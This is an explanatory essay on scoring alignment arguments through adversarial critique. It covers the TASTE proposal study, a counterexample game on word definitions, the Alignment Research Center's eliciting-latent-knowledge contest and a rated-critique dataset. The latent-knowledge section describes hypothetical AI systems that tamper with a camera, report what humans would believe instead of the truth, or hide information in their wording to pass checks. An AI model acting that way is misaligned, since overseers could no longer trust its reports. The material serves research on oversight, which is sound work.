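# Scoring AI-generated alignment arguments by adversarial critique

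## Why arguments about AI safety are scored by attacking them

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of this research is experimental and some is mathematical, but much of it consists of arguments, for example that a certain training method would produce a deceptive model or that a certain monitoring scheme would catch one. Adversarial critique is a way of scoring such arguments. People or AI systems try to refute an argument, a judge decides whether they succeeded, and the score records the result.

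A conceptual alignment argument is a case for a claim about making AI safe that rests on reasoning, with no accessible experiment or proof to settle it. Here is an invented one, short enough to take apart:

> Two AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous errors, so a plan both approve has at most a 1% chance of hiding one.

The plan might be to train a new model or to release it. Real arguments of this kind are longer and often depend on claims about systems that nobody has built yet. But like the toy version, they usually go from a premise that sounds like a measurement, through a short inference, to a conclusion that somebody might act on.

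### Proofs, benchmarks and arguments

Each step of a mathematical proof must follow from earlier ones by rules that a computer can apply, so once software has accepted a proof, nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it in a language that lets software check every step.

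A benchmark result is weaker than a proof, but it can still be checked against correct answers that are known independently, called ground truth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That score is meaningful because the people who set the problems know the answers.

In the argument about the two reviewers, anyone can check that 10% of 10% is 1%, but checking the conclusion for real plans would require a list of the dangerous errors that both reviewers missed. If anyone had that list, the errors would no longer be hidden. One could also wait to see which approved plans go wrong, but the argument was meant to avoid that wait.

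Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, trace the difficulty to the subject itself. They separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Someone trying to make a model more capable can train it, test it, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful that its developers never intended, and they can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. So they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Reasoning from those results to the deployed model's behavior requires a conceptual argument, even when the results themselves are experimental.

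Expert consensus can stay wrong for a long time in such conditions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light must travel through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That delay did little harm, but a mistaken argument that a powerful AI system is safe might not be decisively tested until someone switches the system on.

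When a conclusion cannot be verified, only the reasoning is left to judge. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues use the term "conceptual reasoning" for work on questions with little evidence and no answer that anyone can practically verify. Their dataset of expert-rated critiques relies on the hope that people can judge a single argument even when they cannot verify its conclusion.

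### Counting sound arguments

Until recently, the effort of writing an argument filtered out some weak ones, but AI has removed much of that effort. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, a complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them apparently machine-written. A commenter there argued that a post used to take much longer to write than to read, so its existence was some evidence that the idea deserved a reader's time. LessWrong, a forum that carries a lot of alignment writing, tightened its rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Its software now automatically rejects posts from both new and established users if they score too high on a detector of AI-written text.

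This evidence is anecdotal, and most of the posts in question are not alignment research. A detector also doesn't help with the present problem, because it estimates who wrote a text, not whether the text is right. Some forum users raised this objection and asked for posts to be judged on their merits. Others replied that AI-written posts tend to be very long, and that judging their merits is what takes the time.

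Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the main finding of an outside assessment, that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as it was a year ago. METR, which carried out the assessment, adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If AI development is speeding up, people will want to know whether safety research is speeding up too, and to find out they need something to count.

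Progress in some safety research is easy to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists "number-go-up" tasks, such as making a model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards), where anyone can see how well the work went. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to measure this way, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. This remaining work mostly produces arguments.

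Suppose a team without AI writes ten arguments in a quarter, six of them sound, and with AI it writes fifty, of which six are still sound. The team has gained nothing by writing five times as much, and its readers now have to sort through forty-four bad arguments instead of four. If thirty of the fifty were sound, the speedup would be real. Telling these two cases apart requires scoring the arguments for soundness. The difference between them could become very large, because Cooper and colleagues expect that once models reach expert level at work that reduces AI risk, AI-assisted output might far exceed what people produce unaided.

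### Why not ask experts which they prefer?

A cheap score would be the preference of experienced researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how far such preferences can carry a benchmark. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety experiments. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four researchers to each. The researchers then met in pairs, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. (A research proposal is not a conceptual argument, but judging one calls for many of the same guesses about future systems.)

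Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgments. It reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher had discussed and marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from those judgments, keeping only the ones where the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experienced researchers are 77% accurate.

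That accuracy figure measures agreement with another researcher's label, since there is no other standard to compare against, and it covers only pairs that somebody had already found clear-cut. The estimate also depends on the method. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and nearly all the others were indistinguishable from chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The scores date from August 2026, so they leave out GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which may do better. The models' scores are also hard to compare directly with people's. One of the researchers conceded in the comments on *TASTE* that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another commenter worked out that each researcher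 had spent about ten minutes per proposal, which is hardly enough to form a considered opinion.

Models do far better when an experiment can measure the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts open-ended problems in AI development and measured how much computation each needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in TASTE and the tasks are different, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of having a measurable outcome. Still, they make it risky to infer a model's judgment on unmeasurable questions from its performance on measurable ones.

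For scoring arguments, the most useful part of TASTE may be the discussion transcripts. In 23% of cases the researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A preference given without reasons doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement. Another person can point out and correct a misreading, but only if the first person has to give a reason.

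### The parts of a critique

Adversarial critique requires the author of an argument to give the reason for its conclusion. It has three roles, and a person or an AI system can fill any of them. The author makes the argument, the critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether the attack succeeds. In one critique round, critics attack the argument, the author may reply or revise it, and the judge rules. A landed objection is one that the judge accepts as damaging to the argument.

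Objections that land differ in how much they damage an argument. Suppose a critic shows that the two reviewers each miss 12% of dangerous errors. The 1% in the example becomes 1.44%, and the author has to correct the figure, but someone relying on the argument would probably carry on much as before. Other objections refute the argument, leaving no reason to rely on it. An argument survives if it finishes the set number of rounds without an objection of this second kind landing.

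The proposal to use this sort of contest on AI systems goes back to *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, which proposed it as a training method. Two AI agents take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the agent that won. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty would be the winning strategy even on questions the judge could not answer alone. The judge never has to inspect a whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing their dispute until they reach a point small enough to check. The researchers showed that in an idealized version with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle a much wider class of problems than by checking one adviser's evidence (PSPACE rather than NP, in the terms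 of complexity theory). In a modest experiment, a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels improved from 59.4% to 88.9% accuracy when two opposed agents chose the pixels. Critique scoring also uses an opponent and a judge, but to grade an argument that already exists.

Philosophers have tested claims with counterexamples for much longer. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates tests the idea that justice means telling the truth and returning what one owes by asking about a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and wants them back. In the most famous modern case, Edmund Gettier's three-page 1963 paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described people who had a justified and true belief but were right only by luck, and so did not seem to know. Most philosophers accepted that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief had failed, though they still disagree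 about what should replace it. Bertrand Russell had published a similar case in 1948, about a man who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. Russell used it to make a different point, so the definition survived, in the sense defined above, for another fifteen years after a counterexample was in print.

### Two flaws in one sentence

The easier of the two flaws in the argument about the two reviewers is that multiplying 10% by 10% assumes their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Two AI systems trained on similar data may well miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research will contain errors nobody detects, and they give shared weights, data and training as a reason to expect correlated results from AI research agents. If the two reviewers miss exactly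 the same errors, the second adds nothing, and 10% of flawed plans get through instead of 1%.

A competent critic will probably find this quickly. The author can then add "provided their misses are independent", and the argument looks repaired.

It is still wrong, because the 1% is the chance that both reviewers approve a plan that hides a dangerous error. The conclusion is about the chance that a plan they both approved hides one, which depends on how many plans were flawed to begin with. If 900 of 1,000 plans have one dangerous error each, and the reviewers miss errors independently and always approve sound plans, then 9 flawed plans get through along with all 100 sound ones. About 8% of the 109 approved plans are dangerous.

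More generally, if *p* is the share of plans that start out flawed and *m* the chance that both reviewers miss the flaw, then

chance that an approved plan is flawed = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

| Plans flawed at the start | Independent misses (*m* = 1%) | Identical misses (*m* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 99% | 50% | 91% |

Even if reviewers miss flaws independently, the 1% ceiling holds only if no more than about half of all plans are flawed to begin with. It is also generous to assume that reviewers always approve sound plans. If together they rejected half of the sound plans, the 8% would become 15%. Nobody knows the real value of *p* for alignment plans, and the formula can't provide it.

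Suppose the critics know to ask about independence but have never thought about starting rates. They make one successful objection, the author adds a proviso to address it, and the revised argument survives every further round even though it is still wrong. Survival may therefore show only that the critics were weak. It is also unclear whether survival rates can fairly compare the work of AI-assisted and unassisted researchers.

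## How rounds are run: attack, reply and revision

The argument about the two reviewers survived its first objection only because the rules let the author add a proviso. Whoever sets up a critique has to decide exactly what the claim is, who attacks it and how often, whether the author may reply or revise the argument, and when the critique ends. These choices affect how many arguments survive, even when their quality stays the same.

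### Fixing the claim

An author can usually answer an objection by reinterpreting the argument so that the objection no longer applies. The toy argument gives a figure for "a plan both approve" without specifying where the plans come from. If a critic cites the batch in which 900 of 1,000 plans are flawed, the author can reply, "I meant plans by competent teams", and nobody can show otherwise. If the author had written down beforehand which plans the figure covers and which errors count as dangerous, everyone would see that the reply changed the claim.

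Even very short claims have this problem. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), AI models attacked definitions of everyday words. One definition of *accuse* involved saying that someone did something wrong, and the critic's counterexample was a mother telling a child "You left the milk out again." Three of five human raters accepted the counterexample, and one thought the definition handled the case correctly. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong or saying that the thing was wrong.

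*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a method for tightening claims as the attack goes on. The method is a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the training would go wrong. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. Since the system predicts the video correctly, something inside it must reflect the tampering. The builder must train an add-on, the reporter, that honestly answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

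The builder may start with a loose idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that proves hard, the builder adds details until the idea is specific enough to break. The forum post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* calls these stages the early game and the late game. Either side may skip details, as a mathematician skips routine steps, but must be able to supply them if needed.

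The rules also fix what counts as a refutation. The breaker has to describe a case in which the trained model understands a question and has the information to give a better answer, but gives an unambiguously wrong one. The training method must handle any such case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop another.

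Whether the toy argument survives could depend on this standard. If any possible case is enough, a critic only has to describe two reviewers who miss exactly the same errors. If the case must be likely, the critic needs evidence of how often real reviewers miss the same errors, and without that evidence the argument survives.

### What won the latent-knowledge contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened the game to outsiders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method. The rules listed nine features of a hard case, and a proposal could qualify without solving the problem if the breaker would need to specify something beyond these to defeat it.

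The Center gave $11,000 in retroactive prizes for four earlier proposals and added the relevant counterexamples to its list. It warned that any counterexample it posted during the contest would apply to later entries, so an idea that would have qualified in January could fail in February.

The Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000 (*ELK prize results*). About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the top prize of $50,000.

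Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a robber might put up a screen showing a false picture of the room, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter gives much the same answer on the last two attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. A reporter that says what a human viewer would believe switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". The Center's counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Inserting "not" there is a tiny change that greatly alters the meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too.

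The largest group of winning proposals would reward a reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by hiding useful information in its choice of words. The Center thought this trick would essentially always be available, so proposals it defeated got at most an honorable mention. Better versions restricted the wording and checked the answers for consistency. To defeat those, the breaker had to suppose that the reporter could hide information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. That was a substantial extra assumption, so these proposals won prizes. The awards therefore reflected how much a critic had to assume to defeat a proposal, which is more informative than recording only whether the proposal survived.

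The Center published a counterexample to every family of winning proposals, although it conceded that one of these counterexamples might not be computationally feasible. Counting each prize as a survival would give 32 survivors out of 197 proposals, but counting only the winning families with no known counterexample would give none.

The Center's staff wrote the list, looked for new counterexamples and judged the results. They acknowledged that they made many fuzzy judgment calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and probably made plenty of mistakes, which they had no time to correct.

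### Choosing critics, and how many

AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment plans, ran contests that paid critics. Its December 2023 event, described in *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, offered prizes of $100, $60 and $40 to the people who added the most critiques, not counting any with a vote score below zero. A critique could name a strength of a plan or a vulnerability. Participants then worked in pairs on one critique, with one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The next day they swapped sides and wrote up their conclusions, for prizes of $400, $250 and $150. The organizers hoped that swapping would help people who knew less about the topic, since they could reuse their opponent's points on the second day and see how the opponent answered them.

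Paying people per critique produces many critiques, but it gives them little reason to improve one that is already good enough to avoid a negative vote. Someone also has to judge the critiques. After an earlier contest, Kabir Kumar, the site's founder, reported that participants had submitted and refined more than 40, and he asked for volunteers to help judge the final 11.

Under the December rules, the people who wrote the plans had no part in these exchanges, and the judges assessed the write-up of a single strength or vulnerability. Because nobody ruled on a plan as a whole, the contest could show that an objection had withstood two days of argument, but not whether the plan had survived.

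AI critics cost less than people and can attack the same argument hundreds of times, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, an AI judge found 36% of the counterexamples valid when Claude Opus 4.5 did all the attacking and repairing, and 21% when three models from different companies took turns. This gap doesn't show that mixing critics is a bad idea, because Opus was probably the most capable of the four models and the mixed chains ran for 50 rounds instead of 10. Valid counterexamples become rarer as a chain goes on, which lowers the average for longer chains. The first attack on each definition is a fairer comparison, and the judge accepted 69% of those counterexamples from Opus and 48% from the mixed group. A definition's chance of surviving the first attack was therefore 31% or 52%, depending on the attacker.

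Adding critics makes it more likely that someone will find a real flaw. It also gives the judge more chances to accept a bad objection. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad objections, and the errors are independent. A sound argument then has a 95% chance of surviving one bad objection, but only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of surviving twenty. Asking each critic for only their strongest objection would limit the number of objections, at the risk of losing a good one that its critic ranked second.

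One might also show critics what others have already tried, so that they look elsewhere. Drucker and Mahowald showed the full history of earlier counterexamples and repairs in half their chains, and only the current definition in the other half. In the Opus chains, 35% of counterexamples were valid with the history and 36% without it.

### Letting the author reply

In the builder-breaker game, the builder can reply to the breaker's scenario before anyone decides who has won. The builder may ask for more details, point out an inconsistency, or argue that the training would have worked in that scenario. If the builder is right, the proposal stands and the breaker has to find another case.

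Without a reply stage, the judge has to catch the critic's misunderstandings alone, and the TASTE discussions showed that these are common. Drucker and Mahowald's setup had no reply stage, and a model had to revise the definition after every counterexample. The judge accepted only 36% of the counterexamples in the Opus chains, so nearly two-thirds of the revisions there answered objections that the judge thought were wrong.

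One definition of *neighbor*, for example, required close proximity. The critic described a rural family whose nearest neighbor lived two miles away. The human raters and Opus all rejected this counterexample because two miles can be close in the countryside. An author allowed to reply could have made the same point and left the definition unchanged.

Replies can also let a persuasive author rescue a bad argument, and they have added little in tests on questions with known answers. Suppose a critic says that the two reviewers' misses may overlap, and the author answers that the reviewers come from different companies. This doesn't show that their misses are independent, though it sounds relevant. One could limit replies to correcting a misreading or supplying evidence, and treat any change to the claim or its premises as a revision.

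Some objections are wrong even though nobody can yet prove it. If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that astronomers saw no such shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. The shift was too small to detect until 1838. A strict judge in 1600 would have ruled that the failure to observe it refuted Copernicus. A judge needs a third verdict, "unanswered", alongside "landed" and "failed", for cases like this.

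### What revision did to definitions

Once the author can revise, the surviving argument may be quite different from the one critics first attacked. Drucker and Mahowald's main experiment followed this process for much longer than any alignment contest has. They chose 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend. One AI model described a realistic case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the cycle repeated 50 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. Each concept went through six of these 50-cycle chains, for 6,000 cycles in total. Claude Opus 4.5 judged a sample of the counterexamples and rated definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for conciseness.

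The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its rated accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of valid counterexamples dropped from 48% to 9%.

These figures would make a survival score look excellent. If a definition had to get through five attacks without a valid counterexample, and the attacks were independent, about 4% of definitions would survive at the starting rate (0.52⁵) and 62% at the final rate (0.91⁵). The definitions had become harder to attack, but according to the same judge, they had hardly become more accurate since round two.

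This was partly because the repairs dealt with one case at a time. The models had instructions not to merely list exceptions, but the longer definitions increasingly read like lists of special cases. Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In the Opus chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

The choice of judge affects how far these results can be trusted. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the Opus chains without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of the same items. Opus was the more lenient in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the model's validity rates as upper limits on what people would accept.

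If Opus was equally lenient throughout, the fall from 48% to 9% is still real. But the people rated only counterexamples from rounds one, three and five, so nobody checked how Opus handled 95-word definitions. No person rated the definitions for accuracy, so the finding that accuracy stopped rising depends entirely on one model's scores, on a five-point scale that could hide small improvements. There was also no human comparison group. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may write better repairs.

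Even so, the same could easily happen to the toy argument. After a few rounds it might read: "If the reviewers' misses are independent, they never reject a sound plan, each flawed plan has exactly one dangerous error and most plans are sound, then a plan both reviewers approve has at most a 1% chance of containing a dangerous error." Critics would struggle to refute this, but a developer with two real reviewers and a set of plans would not know whether any of the four conditions held.

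### Repairs that teach something

Sometimes adding a condition is the right repair. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Lakatos (1963) distinguished several ways to respond to a counterexample, using a classroom dialogue about solids with flat faces. The class has noticed that the number of corners minus edges plus faces always seems to be 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that begins by imagining the solid as hollow, with a thin rubber surface. After cutting out one face, you can stretch the rest flat on the blackboard.

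A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. Counting both surfaces, vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil tells the teacher to give up the conjecture, but there are other options. One is to deny that the object is a proper solid, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another is exception-barring, where the author keeps the rule but excludes the awkward case ("except for solids with a hollow inside") or limits it to a class of solids that seems safe.

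Lakatos's method of lemma-incorporation starts by finding which step of the proof fails. For the hollow cube, the stretching step fails because the inner and outer surfaces aren't connected, so removing one face can't make the whole surface lie flat. The repaired rule covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This condition explains the counterexample and also handles cases that nobody in the class has raised. For a picture frame, for example, the sum is 0. A frame has no hollow inside, so a rule that excludes only hollow solids still wrongly covers it. The condition taken from the proof correctly excludes the frame because its surface can't be stretched flat either.

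A judge can test any repair by checking whether it deals with a case the critic hasn't mentioned. Here are four ways the toy argument's author might respond to the batch in which 90% of plans are flawed. They all assume that reviewers miss flaws independently and always approve sound plans. As before, *p* is the share of plans that start out flawed and *m* is the chance that both reviewers miss the flaw.

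| Response | Revised claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monster-barring | At most 1%; a batch that bad doesn't contain real plans | The author can dismiss any bad batch in the same way |
| Excluding the case | At most 1%, unless 90% of plans start out flawed | Fails again at 80%, where the chance is 3.8% |
| Retreating to safe ground | At most 1%, if no more than one plan in ten starts out flawed | Correct, but gives no figure for worse batches |
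| Building in the missing premise | *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*) | Gives the right figure for every starting rate |

The last response comes from finding the faulty step, where the argument left out the starting rate. Readers of the repaired version learn that they need to estimate *p* before using it.

The builder's successive proposals in *Eliciting latent knowledge* improved in this way too. The builder first suggested training the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently. The breaker replied that the reporter might learn to say what a human viewer would believe. So the builder had a person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers and then supply the true answers. That would catch a reporter that copied the viewers' mistakes, but not one that worked out everything a human could infer and still missed an attack based on physics that humans don't know. The builder then proposed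 AI assistants to teach people that physics. The breaker responded with a world where training a network to predict the video takes far fewer resources than discovering and explaining what it has learned. None of these proposals solved the problem, but each counterexample showed what the next one would have to handle. The rules treated each as a new proposal, so the earlier ones still counted as defeated.

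### Recording what is left of the claim

Suppose the toy argument's author replaces the numerical estimate with "A plan that both reviewers approve may still hide a dangerous error." No critic will refute that. If the score records only whether a claim survives criticism, this sentence scores as well as a correct and useful estimate. Authors who want high scores will learn this, and so will AI systems if developers train them on such scores.

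A score therefore has to record how much content the final claim retains. The simplest way is to keep both the original and final versions and compare the decisions they would support. Suppose a developer is willing to release any plan with less than a 2% chance of hiding a dangerous error. Under the original argument, the developer could release any plan that both reviewers approved. Under the version with the formula, it could do so only if no more than about 67% of plans start out flawed, still assuming that reviewers miss errors independently and always approve sound plans. Under the version without numbers, the developer couldn't use approval to determine whether a plan meets the 2% limit.

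The formula is less reassuring than the original claim because the original was wrong. Losing content is not necessarily a fault in a repair. The record should show that critics refuted the 1% ceiling and that a conditional estimate replaced it, so that nobody credits the author with defending the ceiling. Length can be a rough warning, since a claim that has grown to nine times its original length has probably picked up exceptions, but a short claim can also be empty.

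### When to stop

Christiano and colleagues hoped to stop when they had either a method they couldn't think of a counterexample to, despite trying hard, or a case that defeated every method they could think of. This stopping rule suits a research group working on one problem, but it is less suited to comparing arguments, because "trying hard" can mean an afternoon for one argument and a year for another.

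Using a fixed number of rounds makes results easier to compare, but the same number can be a harsher test on some topics than on others. In the Opus chains, 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of *neighbor* were valid, against 12% for *mistake*, and such differences were fairly consistent across chains. Stopping after several rounds without a successful objection has a different drawback, which is that arguments pass sooner when the critics are weaker.

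Drucker and Mahowald's results suggest keeping the revision stage short. In the Opus chains, 69% of counterexamples were valid at the first attack, 42% to 50% over the next two, and 17% to 30% over the last five, but every invalid one still prompted a rewrite. It would probably be better to allow two or three rounds of revision, then freeze the text and give it to new critics who have not seen the earlier exchange. Any argument that survived would then have withstood an attack on its final version. Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment arguments.

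No stopping rule can guarantee that the critics have found every mistake. Lakatos remarks that mistakes in informal mathematical proofs may go unnoticed for decades or even centuries, and mathematicians agree about what counts as a mistake far more often than alignment researchers do. Sometimes a different critic helps more than another round. For example, a doctor who regularly interprets screening tests, where confusion about starting rates is well known, might have refuted the toy argument in a few minutes.

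## Deciding whether an objection succeeds

If that doctor objected that the toy argument ignores starting rates, someone would still have to decide whether the objection was right. Critics can object to sound arguments as easily as to bad ones. In the definitions experiment, the AI critics always had another counterexample, and people accepted only about a third of those they checked. If every objection counted as a success, every argument would fail and the score would be useless.

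The judge can't decide by checking the argument's conclusion, because if anyone could do that there would be no need for critics.

### Judging an argument without settling the question

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) say that people can judge a single argument more easily, and with less disagreement, than the conclusion it bears on. They add that seeing the argument next to what others have already said helps, and that rating one aspect at a time sometimes helps too.

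One example is utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever produces the most total wellbeing. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob could reply that our moral intuitions about cases like the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, or that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amount of wellbeing is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first reply is more central, that the second is harder to dispute, and that the second is nearly irrelevant if Alice was only talking about finite cases.

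Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't give much theoretical justification for this. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. They also need a second claim, that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Their only support for it is that people usually reach philosophical conclusions through arguments. Two people could agree on the merits of every argument about utilitarianism and still weigh them differently.

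The first claim is plausible for the toy argument. Anyone who works through the batch of 1,000 plans can see that the objection about starting rates succeeds, even though nobody knows how often real pairs of AI reviewers approve a dangerous plan.

### Seven ratings for each critique

Each entry in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset has a position text, which may be a bare claim or a long argument, and a critique that tries to refute it. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

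| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements are true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism |
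| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

One position text is meant to show that purely factual premises can establish what someone ought to do. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

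One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what somebody believes, which anyone can do without sharing the belief, so the objection fails even though it sounds right. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a verdict after little reasoning. A second critique locates the "ought" in the other premise, because the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true includes the claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

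### Why strength and centrality go together

The rubric defines centrality and strength numerically. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. A strength of 0.6 means that a reader who had believed the attacked claims should now be 60% less confident in them.

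Multiplying the two gives the proportion by which the critique refutes the position as a whole. A product of 0.25 means someone who had found the position convincing should lower their confidence by a quarter.

Raters often can't agree on centrality and strength separately. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails an extremely important test, but the test is unimportant. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that the system passes every important test, and strong but not central if its target is only the claim that the system passes this particular test. For a real critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, one rater gave a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the raters almost agreed on how much damage the critique did. Cooper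 and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to resolve differences over either number alone.

The product is also more useful than the overall rating for scoring an argument. The overall rating starts from the product but also reflects the critique's insight, errors and writing. In the rubric's example, a perfect refutation in a rambling, error-filled critique might get only 0.5 overall, although the position is just as wrong as if the critique were well written. Adding bad points to a critique normally doesn't change the product either. If nine of its ten arguments fail and the tenth refutes the position, the judge should give full credit for the tenth.

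Several rules stop critics from earning points with objections that would fit almost any position. "The position does not justify its claims" gets a strength of about zero unless the critic says which claims and why. An appeal to what most philosophers think also gets about zero. If the critic attacks one important claim and one trivial claim but refutes only the trivial one, strength must be very low, because the objection's centrality came from the important claim.

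Other rules favor the author. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This protects authors from critics who misread them, but it also rewards vagueness, since a critic may have to refute two or three readings to get a high score. Writing down the exact claim before the first round would remove some of the advantage of being vague. Raters also rate an objection as somewhat weaker if a small, obvious change to the position would avoid it. They make an exception for proposed methods, so pointing out an obvious loophole in an alignment technique should still score highly even if the loophole is easy to close.

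### One person rated almost everything

The dataset in the 2025 paper had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Most positions came from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and others came from students' philosophy coursework. Rating a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. Except in some early ratings, the raters could not see the source of a critique, though they could often guess when a model had written it. Cooper and colleagues report that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

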